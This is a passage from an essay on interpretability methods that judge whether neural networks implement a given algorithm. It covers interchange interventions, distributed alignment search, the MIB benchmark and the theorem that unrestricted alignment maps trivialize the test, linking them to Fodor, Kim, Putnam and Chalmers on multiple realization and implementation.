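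This is useful for removing an objection, but it adds no evidence. Every high-level event in the handmade network, the damaged copy and the circuit with D1 and D2 is some particular pattern of activation. The token-level view is therefore true of all three, whether the algorithm fits the swaps perfectly, in three cases out of four, or no better than chance, so it can't be a reason to believe that we are in one of these cases rather than another.

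Fodor's tolerance of exceptions can do harm here, because an apparent exception in a network is usually worth investigating before accepting it as one. A researcher with 192 successes out of 256 might treat the 64 failures as exceptions and keep the algorithm, as economists keep their generalizations about money. Economists have little choice, because nobody could list the physical forms of every payment. But in the damaged copy, all the failures have one cause, the missing connections from H3, and an experimenter can find it in an afternoon.

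### Local reduction as a rival reading

A follower of Kim could say that the method never needed Fodor's view. For a local reduction, Kim requires bridge laws only within one type of structure, S. The high-level laws, restricted to S, must then follow from those bridge laws and the low-level laws.

We can take S to be the handmade network, including its weights. The bridge statement for "first pair same" is that B1 is 1 exactly when H1 equals H2. With similar statements for the other variables, the algorithm's equations follow from the network's. This derivation doesn't depend on a state having different realizers in different systems. Kim adds in a footnote that Fodor seems to accept local reductions but calls them explanations, so the two may not disagree when only one network is at issue.

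Kim also considers the objection that brains differ between people and change over time within one person, so laws that hold for a whole species may be unattainable. He replies that each system still falls under some structure, even if too few others share it for anyone to bother studying it. A trained network with frozen weights is an extreme case because its structure has only one kind of member, although many people do study it.

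The reading is mostly right, but deriving the algorithm's laws is not quite enough. The circuit with D1 and D2 also has bridge statements. B1 is 1 exactly when D1 is 1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. So B1 equals B2 exactly when D2 is 1, which is when the answer is "yes". All the algorithm's equations, read as generalizations about ordinary runs, follow from the circuit's, but half of the swaps still fail.

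Kim also holds that an instance of a high-level property has exactly the causal powers of the state that realizes it. D1 has no power over the answer, so in this circuit B1 has none either, and the algorithm's arrow from B1 to the answer is wrong. With this principle added, a local reduction comes very close to a fixed state map. For claims about one network, the method is closer to Kim's view than to Fodor's.

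This difference also matters when a researcher claims that two networks use the same algorithm. Kim illustrates the problem with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If people had confirmed "jade is green" with millions of samples and then discovered that every sample was jadeite, they would have no evidence about nephrite. Kim applies the same reasoning to pain in humans and Martians, and concludes that pain isn't a scientific kind. His conclusion is too strong for algorithms, since the 24 reordered copies of the handmade network use the same algorithm in any useful sense. But he is right about the evidence. If a researcher has tested an algorithm in one network, finding that a second network solves the same task gives little reason to think that it uses the same steps.

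### One algorithm in many networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition incorporates multiple realization because it identifies an algorithm by the set of all networks that could implement it.

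Nobody can list that set, so they sample from it by making variants of each network, altering only parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. They then test whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. They measure resemblance by how well a linear formula predicts one set of activations from the other. The resulting score, which they call congruity, is near 1 if the two networks share an algorithm, because each comparison should then be equally likely to go either way. It is 0 if a network always resembles its own variant more.

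They first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so the networks' outputs hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

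They then turned to two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and a task where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already traced the parts responsible and found one arrangement in GPT-2 and a different one shared by Pythia models of different sizes. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for unclear reasons.

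The result within Pythia is a modest case of multiple realization. A model with 2.8 billion parameters can't correspond unit for unit to one with 160 million, yet the two seem to solve the task in the same way. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could then interpret the small model and apply the result to the large one. The low score between families illustrates Kim's warning, since someone who had tested an algorithm only in GPT-2 would have been wrong to assume that Pythia used it too.

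But the method finds only fairly similar realizers. For each sorting or counting algorithm, all 100 networks were derived from one hand-coded original, by training each network so that interventions on it had the same effects as interventions on the original. Fodor had in mind realizers as different as neurons and silicon. Two networks could carry out the same steps even if no linear formula related their activations. Their congruity would then be low, even if each had a state map that passed every swap.

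## How the match is tested in trained networks

We could check the handmade network on paper because we knew what every unit did and there were only sixteen inputs. A trained network usually has too many possible inputs to try, and nobody knows in advance which activations, if any, stand for "first pair same". Researchers therefore have to search for a match and then estimate how good it is from a sample of interventions.

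### Swapping activations between two runs

The Stanford AI Lab explains interchange interventions with a small network that adds three numbers correctly. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, S, and then adds the third, and that the hidden unit L holds the subtotal. One test of this takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the source input, 4, 5, 6, and store the value of L.
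2. Run the network on the base input, 1, 3, 5, as far as the layer that contains L.
3. Overwrite L with the stored value and let the run continue.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S is 9 on the source, so 9 replaces the base's subtotal of 4, and the answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
5. Compare the two answers.

If the network also outputs 14, the swap supports the hypothesis. These inputs make a good test because other hypotheses about L predict different outputs. The output would be 9 if L had no effect, 12 if it held only the first number, 10 if it held the third, and 15 if it held the total. A source of 2, 2, 9 would make a poor test because its subtotal is also 4. The correct prediction would then be 9, so a unit with no effect would pass.

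The stored value always comes from a real input, but the combination of swapped and unswapped activations may never occur in an ordinary run.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) ÷ (all swaps tried)

We can work this out for the earlier two-unit network, whose middle units, K1 and K2, hold P1 and P2 in coordinates turned by 20 degrees. The network should output 1 only if P1 and P2 are both 1, and we set it to do so whenever the sum its output unit recovers is above 1.8. The four inputs give sixteen pairs of a base and a source. We want to swap P1 and leave P2 unchanged.

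| What the experimenter swaps | Correct answers | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| A unit with no effect on the output | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| K1 | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| P1, after turning the coordinates back | 16 of 16 | 100% |

K1 scores 87.5%, but a unit with no effect on the output would score 75%, because the algorithm's answer changes in only four of the sixteen swaps. Swapping K1 produces three of those four changes and also changes one answer that should have stayed the same. An IIA therefore means little without the score that an inert or random choice would get on the same pairs.

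### Distributed alignment search

To get the last row of the table, we had to know that the angle was 20 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way of learning such a change of coordinates. The researcher first fixes several things:

- the trained network, whose weights stay frozen
- the high-level model
- the layer and, in a language model, the text token at which to intervene
- the number of dimensions, k, to swap for each high-level variable

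The search then learns an orthogonal matrix, R, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. It starts from a random R and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out the correct answer after the swap.
2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each set of activations at the chosen layer by R.
3. Replace k of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and keep the rest.
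4. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to ordinary activations, and finish the run.
5. Adjust R slightly to make the algorithm's answer more probable.

If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and M keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to 0, steps 2 to 4 put this in place of h_b:

h_new = R⁻¹(M R h_s + (1 − M) R h_b)

Step 5 needs a loss, a number that is lower when the swap works better. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which here is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and approaches 0 as p approaches 1. With several variables, each has its own source and set of coordinates.

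DAS learns only from the answers, so the researcher doesn't have to specify which activations represent the variable. But the researcher does supply the algorithm, and DAS searches for any coordinates that make it succeed. The search can also overfit, because in a layer of 4,096 activations, R has 16.8 million entries, and some of them may fit the training pairs by accident. The researcher should therefore freeze R after training and measure IIA on pairs not used in training. Some recent versions, including the one in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), learn only the k directions they will swap, so they have far fewer numbers to fit.

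### The equality network after a rotation

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS and tested it on networks that had learned the hierarchical equality task. They represented each object by a random vector, trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 units on 1.92 million examples, and confirmed that the networks answered perfectly for objects they had never seen. They then compared three high-level models that all solve the task. The first computes both equality relations, the second computes only the relation in the first pair, and the third only stores which object came first.

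They also looked for matches that needed no rotation. In one baseline, they assigned each variable a block of neighboring neurons and tried different blocks. In another, they replaced the rotation that DAS had learned with the closest arrangement of individual neurons. The table gives the best score for each layer. Half the answers are "yes", so guessing scores about 50%.

| High-level model and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
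|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, DAS | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Both relations, blocks of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Both relations, neurons closest to the rotation | 73% | 56% | 48% |
| First relation only, DAS | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| First object, DAS | 52% | 55% | 52% |

The three-step algorithm fits the first layer after a rotation but poorly before it. By the later layers the network has probably begun to combine the two relations, so swapping one disturbs the other. The last row shows that DAS could not make every hypothesis succeed in these networks.

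These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the pairs used to train R and are the best of three runs. Geiger and colleagues plotted accuracy on 19,200 held-out pairs separately. They found no match among individual neurons, but their search was far too incomplete to prove that none exists. They estimated that trying all of the about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32 would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

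A perfect score can still mislead about what the network represents. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested whether part of the coordinates that DAS had found for "first pair same" simply stored the first object. They trained a second rotation inside those coordinates to find such a part. Swapping it gave 51% accuracy, no better than guessing, so the network seems to represent the relation itself.

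The same check gave a different result for BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation could separate out the identity of a single word from those coordinates with an IIA of up to 98%. The coordinates stored the identities of the two words rather than the entailment relation, which later layers could still work out from them.

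### A price comparison in a language model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" only if a given price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. It is a small model by current standards, and they had struggled to find a reasoning task with intermediate steps that the open models of the time could do well.

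The original DAS requires researchers to guess the number of dimensions or try several. Wu and colleagues made it learnable as well, and found that each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions at its location. They trained a separate rotation at each of many text tokens in seven layers, and tested four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Typical score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
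| Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then finish | 90% | 50% |
| Check each limit separately, then combine the results | 86% | 50% |
| Find the middle of the range and measure the distance from it | 70% | 60% |
| Store the whole range as one variable, then compare | 72% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the limits. The gap between the two pairs of algorithms is large, and even larger after adjusting for their different baselines. The coordinates also kept working when the researchers changed the price range, the surrounding text or the words for the answer.

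Failed swaps are harder to interpret. A network that gets 15% of ordinary questions wrong will fail some swaps even if the algorithm is right, though the best IIA can exceed 85% because a swap sometimes corrects an error. But when Wu and colleagues used only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly, the IIA for the two-limit algorithm rose only from 86% to 88%. Ordinary errors therefore don't explain most of the failures, and the algorithm is probably an approximation of what Alpaca does. The IIA was still 71% on inputs that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that Alpaca processes those inputs in much the same way.

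Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The best IIA was 69%, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer. The search could even find coordinates that made this network output "dog" and "give", but the scores fell to zero when they changed the instructions or tried the same coordinates in another random network. Geiger and colleagues had found a related effect in untrained equality networks, where DAS raised the IIA when the hidden layers were very large but not when they were small. Larger networks have more accidental structure that the search can exploit, so this control matters most for large models, which are the ones people most want to interpret.

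### A common benchmark

These studies each used their own tasks, inputs and baselines, so their scores are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Half of it covers finding which components of a network matter for a task, and the other half covers causal abstraction. For the second half, researchers submit a location in a language model, an invertible map from its activations to new coordinates, and a list of the coordinates that stand for a given variable. For most tasks, the benchmark then measures IIA on fixed pairs of inputs, including a private set that the researchers never see. It excludes pairs in which the model answers either input incorrectly.

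The choice of pairs affects which variables the test can distinguish. In the multiple-choice tasks, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base has choices A, B, C and D with D correct, and the source has choices M, N, P and Q with N correct. Swapping the position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base. Swapping the letter should make it answer "N". If both questions used the letters A to D in order, the two swaps would have the same result, and the test could not distinguish position from letter.

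Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with several simpler methods. The table gives average scores across the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | All activations at the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (questions about colors) | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 46% (68%) |
| Letter of the right answer (questions about colors) | 94% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 77% (100%) |
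| Position of the right answer (school science) | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (72%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 53% (62%) |
| Country of a city | 58% (64%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (53%) |

DAS usually did best, but it had an advantage because it is the only method here that uses the algorithm to learn its coordinates. Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as a large set of rarely active features without reference to any algorithm, did no better than individual neurons. None of the methods produced convincing evidence of a variable for carrying the one when adding numbers.

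The 100% in the last column is somewhat suspect because, late in a run, the activations at the final text token already contain the answer. Copying all of them from the source also copies the source's answer, whatever steps produced it, so an "answer" variable is almost guaranteed a perfect score at the best layer. The position variable is a harder and more useful test because it has to be separated from the answer.

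Later in 2025 the organizers of an interpretability workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the half of the competition on causal variables. By adding non-linear steps to DAS, the team raised the best score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 64% to 79%. Arad and colleagues caution that a more flexible map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

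Researchers were still using DAS and IIA widely in 2026, for example in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). Controls vary between studies. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), which studies how language models process grammar, trained a second intervention for every learned one, using the same sentences with the labels flipped. This is good practice because it gives some idea of how much training alone can change the output.

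The method can also fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), learned swaps of a carry digit gave the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version of a model and 12.5% in another. The scores were about as low on the problems that the researchers had used to choose the intervention, so the main problem was that the search had not found a usable variable, rather than overfitting.

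### What a high score establishes

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs directly shows that the experimenter can usually make the network give the algorithm's answer by swapping the chosen coordinates. A classifier trained to read the variable off the activations could not show this.

Researchers usually also want to conclude that the network computes the variable and relies on it in ordinary use. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) includes this conclusion in its definition of IIA, taking a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues more cautiously hold that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one.

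Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, argue that even a perfect IIA is not enough in general, because it compares only outputs. If an algorithm computes one intermediate value from another, swapping each value separately could give the right answers even if, in the network, the first value reached the output by a route that bypassed the second. The two positions are closer than they look, because the theorem behind Wu and colleagues' claim concerns every intervention that the abstraction covers, whereas an experiment tries a few thousand swaps and usually checks only the final answer.

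Méloux and colleagues tested which of more than thirty measures could tell correct high-level descriptions of a system from broken ones. They used ten simulated systems whose correct description is already known, including a gas of colliding particles, a population of predators and prey, a logic circuit, an early microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a written program. For each system, they supplied the correct state map and made broken versions by altering the high-level model, the map or the conditions. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, and those that compare only ordinary behavior or stored information did badly.

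They also designed six subtler faults, most of which can be detected only with the right intervention. IIA detected two of them, while their own measure, causal abstraction error, detected all six. To compute it, they intervene on one or more high-level variables at a time and average the disagreement between the two models. They also disturb the low-level variables that the map leaves out, which should make no difference if the high-level model is complete. Without this step, the measure missed two of the faults.

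IIA can miss such a fault. Suppose we add a unit Z to the handmade network that flips the answer whenever Z is 1. If Z is 0 on every input we use, every swap of "first pair same" will succeed and the IIA will be 100%. But the researcher's claim that nothing else affects the answer is still false, and setting Z to 1 would show this.

The comparison is not quite neutral, because the same team designed the new measure and the faults. Also, only two of the ten systems leave any variables out of the map, so the extra check applied only to those two. But an interpretability researcher would want to know about these faults, and disturbing the activations outside the map takes little compute.

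About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken descriptions, but rarer errors take more. In the compiled transformers, which rank the items in a list, Méloux and colleagues tested a false description that goes wrong only when the first item is the smallest. This happens in one in ten lists of ten items, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. It takes roughly 3/p random trials to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects a fraction p of cases, or about three million trials for the one-in-a-million errors of the handmade network. A few thousand successful swaps are therefore good evidence against common errors but almost no evidence against errors this rare.

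Méloux and colleagues also had an advantage over users of DAS because they wrote the state maps themselves and knew which were correct. They acknowledge that their measure alone cannot rule out a map made complicated enough to pass. DAS reduces this risk by allowing only rotations and reflections, but the definition of IIA does not require this restriction.

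## Unrestricted maps and the result that any network implements any algorithm

Unrestricted alignment maps give researchers a freedom that philosophers of mind encountered decades earlier, when they asked what conditions a physical object must meet to run a program.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument with a rock, the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Putnam groups together all the physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute and calls the group s1, and does the same for the other minutes up to s7. The rock is never in exactly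 the same total state twice, so the groups don't overlap. He then defines two larger groups:

- a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
- b = s2 or s4 or s6

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a while the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A different grouping would match the rock to a different machine. Shagrir reports that John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

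Putnam's construction is a pairing in the sense used earlier, with one entry for each stage of what actually happened. Some critics object that a group like "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is unnatural, but Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could settle this. He objects instead that the pairing covers only a single run. In a real implementation, any state that counts as A would lead to one that counts as B, even if the surroundings had been slightly different. The object also needs states for the transitions that the machine could have made but didn't.

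Chalmers then shows that these demands are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone leaves it. Suppose also that the machine has two further states, C and D, that alternate. We can map the clock's successive states to A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D when it is at 2. This mapping makes all the required counterfactuals true. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

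Chalmers's remedy is to consider machines whose states have several components. To implement such a machine, an object must have a separate part for each component, with the right causal relations among the parts. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to counterfactuals, but that dispute is about minds, and claims about a network's algorithm require counterfactuals.

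Constructive abstraction includes both of Chalmers's demands. "First pair same" and "second pair same" must correspond to separate groups of units, and swaps must have the right effect even in combinations that no input produces. A rock would fail this test. But an alignment map re-describes the network before anyone divides it into parts, so whoever chooses the map also chooses the parts.

### The theorem

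Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this choice is enough to make the test empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations from which the network gives that answer, without a tie.
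4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own unit, in an order that respects the algorithm's arrows, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, however strange the algorithm's intermediate steps. The map works on one layer at a time and cannot change the inputs or the answers. The result covers all interventions that use values from actual inputs, so no interchange intervention can fail.

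The assumptions are fairly mild. All possible texts and all digital images of a given size can be put in a numbered list. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network used in most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer. They also checked 1.28 million inputs in small networks that had learned the equality task and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail because a language model may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

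The handmade network breaks the second assumption. The rival algorithm compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and the network's first layer has the same activations for some inputs that this algorithm treats differently, so no alignment map of this kind, however complicated, could make the network implement it. Networks that discard information can fall outside the theorem, but trained networks apparently discard much less than one might expect.

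### How the proof builds the map

We can follow the construction in the handmade network if we add a layer before the others that only copies the four inputs. For the algorithm, we can take one that nobody would seriously propose:

- V = 1 if at least three of the four objects are 1
- W = 1 if V equals the correct answer
- the output is "yes" if V equals W

This always gives the correct answer but is needlessly indirect. V and W each depend on all four objects, so we can't divide the four copied values into one group for V and another for W. An unrestricted map solves this problem in four steps.

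1. Number the sixteen inputs from 1 to 16, and replace the four activations with four coordinates that each contain the input's number. Input 14 becomes 14, 14, 14, 14.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for V and the second for W. The rule for each is a lookup table from input numbers to values. The other two coordinates are spare.
3. List the combinations that swaps can create. If the base is input 14 and the source is input 2, swapping V gives 2, 14, 14, 14. Work out the algorithm's answer for each combination, with V from one input and W from another.
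4. Assign each new combination to a pattern of activations that no input produces and from which the network gives the answer found in step 3.

Suppose the base is input 14 (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is input 2 (0, 0, 0, 1). V is 1 and W is 0 in the base, while V is 0 in the source. After the swap, V equals W, so the algorithm outputs "yes". The map can turn 2, 14, 14, 14 into the activations 0.7, 0.2, 0, 1. The values within the two pairs differ by 0.5 and 1, so the rest of the network also outputs "yes".

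There are infinitely many patterns to choose from, because for every t between 0 and 1, the activations t, t, 0, 1 lead to "no" and t + 0.5, t, 0, 1 lead to "yes". There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to choose a base, a source for V and a source for W. Sixteen of the resulting combinations are ordinary states. The map needs unused patterns for the other 4,080, and using a different one for each keeps the map invertible. Every swap now succeeds, although the layer only copies its input.

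Sutter and colleagues' proof does the same thing in the general case, one layer at a time. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so each coordinate can take a different value for every state. Any pattern that clearly leads to some answer is surrounded by a region of patterns that lead to the same answer, and the unused patterns come from that region.

This is Putnam's method with a larger table. The map assigns values to the algorithm's variables one network state at a time, which works because every input has its own state. Beyond that, the network only has to be able to produce each answer. So the token-level correspondence is all that connects the network to the algorithm. In the equality task, the 240 swaps that the pairing did not settle made the test informative. If any alignment map is allowed, a researcher can write one that makes those swaps succeed too,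 and they no longer provide evidence. Placing no limit on the map is therefore, in effect, a return to the token-level view.

### What training can find

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found from a sample of swaps. Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments, replacing the rotation with a more flexible map called a RevNet. This is a neural network in which every layer can be run backwards, so the whole map is invertible. They could make it more complex by adding or widening layers, and they measured IIA on held-out swaps.

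On the equality task, rotations again gave poor scores for the three-step algorithm in the third layer. A ten-layer RevNet gave close to perfect scores in all three layers of the network. The earlier evidence that the network has partly combined the two relations by its later layers therefore depends on allowing only linear maps. The RevNet also reached over 80% IIA in untrained networks with random weights.

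A further experiment tested networks with known algorithms on the task of checking that x3 = x4 and that at least one of x1 = x2 and x5 = x6 holds. The first algorithm computes "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6", then joins them with "or". The second computes "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", then joins this with "x3 = x4" using "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. With a linear map, the correct algorithm scored essentially 100% in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With a RevNet, the difference almost vanished in the first network and disappeared in the second, so the more powerful method could no longer identify the correct algorithm.

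They then studied Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of naming who receives something (indirect object identification), as in the earlier sentence about John and Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first. If so, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first. With a RevNet at the middle layer, this algorithm fit models of all four sizes perfectly when their weights were random. It also fit the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, though less accurately, even though those models never learn the task.

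A model that can't do the task can still have an IIA near 100%, even though IIA is meant to test how the model does the task. Strictly, such a model doesn't satisfy the definition of abstraction, because when the source is the same as the base, the swap changes nothing and the model's wrong answer stays wrong. But randomly chosen pairs almost never include this case. A researcher should therefore always report a network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA. This would reveal the random models, though not a capable model that uses some other algorithm.

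More complex maps scored higher, especially early in training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training to the end. A four-layer one did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The variable is therefore easier to find in the trained model. Maps for random models failed when the test sentences contained names that were not used to train the maps.

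The RevNet failed with one algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first object and computes everything else afterwards. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, the score for guessing, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if its assumptions hold. The RevNet fitted more than 99% of its training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues concluded that the network still contained the first object's identity but that the RevNet was too small to use it. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both equality relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states that disagreed on at least one. A map therefore has to make extremely fine distinctions to tell apart objects whose states agree on both relations.

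In these experiments, a moderately sized RevNet failed to learn an accurate map for the algorithm that stores the first object, but it found nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms, including some for networks with random weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this to show that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are strikingly hard to learn, but the results support that mainly for the algorithm that stores the first object. Even there, the failure is a weak safeguard, since it depends on the size of the RevNet as much as on the network under study.

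### A circuit that computes the answer early

The circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard built from D1 and D2 is a small example of what a flexible map can add. The circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm only if we are allowed to replace D2, which already holds the final answer, with a variable that is 1 when D1 equals D2.

In the earlier base 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0. In the new description, "first pair same" is 1 and "second pair same" is 0. If we set "first pair same" to 0, the two variables are equal and the algorithm outputs "yes". The map defines D2 as 1 exactly when these two variables are equal, so we make the same change in the circuit by setting D2 to 1, which the circuit copies to the output.

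The algorithm's last step compares the two relations. After this intervention, the conversion back to D1 and D2 makes that comparison, and the circuit only passes on the result. The larger table in the proof has the same defect, because whoever builds it must work out the algorithm's answer for every combination before choosing an activation pattern. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes this point about an even simpler system. We can match each step of any computation with a number in the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the mapping then only lists the steps. In all these cases, the map contains the computation that the system was supposed to perform.

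### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, on their definition, a network implements every algorithm for its task if we allow every alignment map, but they are inclined to keep the definition. On an interventionist view, explaining an outcome means identifying what we could change to get a different one. Abstraction provides this whatever the map, because it guarantees that we can, in principle, control the network through the algorithm's variables, and it lets us set one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. If we want to explain only one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, in one artifact at one time, they find it hard to see what more we could ask of a causal explanation.

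In practice, we usually see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to predict what it will do in other cases or after further training. We may not know exactly which cases belong to the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore separate whether a system implements an algorithm from whether citing that algorithm gives a good explanation. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the three-step algorithm. If she can also tell up arrows from down arrows, we should expect her to manage a version with shapes and arrows. The lookup table in the proof doesn't support this prediction because it has no entries for arrows.

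This position is consistent, and it correctly identifies what the lookup table lacks. But it makes the claim "the network implements this algorithm" nearly always true, so interpretability researchers learn almost nothing by establishing it. To conclude that the network goes through the algorithm's steps in ordinary use, they need a second argument that doesn't rely on the success of the swaps.

The guaranteed control is also less impressive than it sounds. In the proof, the experimenter already knows the algorithm's answer and puts the network into some state that produces it. Anyone who knew the answer could get the same result by overwriting the output. Woodward's rules for interventions don't exclude the proof's manipulation, although they appear to, since they forbid a manipulation from reaching its effect by another route. The rules apply to a chosen set of variables, and in the map's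 coordinates the experimenter has changed only one. Franklin-Hall's objection that interventionists need a prior limit on variables therefore applies fully here.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious limit is to allow only linear maps, as DAS already does. One reasonable argument for this is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can directly use information that lies along a direction, but it could not undo a ten-layer RevNet. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they relate brain recordings to models. Linear maps also gave the right result in the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm.

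Restricting the maps to linear ones would also exclude the circuit with D1 and D2. After a swap of "first pair same", the answer must be "yes" exactly when an odd number of these three values are 1: D1 on the source, D1 on the base, and D2 on the base. With a linear map, the new D2 is a weighted sum of values from the two runs, and no cutoff on a weighted sum can separate odd counts from even ones.

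Networks don't have to store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, that learned to repeat a list of symbols. The direction of a vector recorded each symbol, and the vector's size recorded the symbol's place in the list. No linear map separates the symbol from its place. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that pretrained large language models store non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

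If only linear maps are allowed, a failed search is ambiguous because the variable may be absent or stored in some other form. A successful search isn't conclusive either. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may partly learn the task itself. Linear maps can also pick up directions that the network does not normally use.

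Some philosophers would instead require the low-level states to be natural in some sense. Chalmers's doubt applies here, as does Fodor's failure to define kinds without circularity. But Chalmers needed an objective standard because he thought that whether something has a mind must be objective. An interpretability researcher can use a weaker standard, such as whether later parts of the network respond to a proposed variable as a unit. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly suggest that predictions will hold up better if an algorithm's variables are native to how the system works. That is a sensible aim, but we can't yet use it to decide which maps to rule out.

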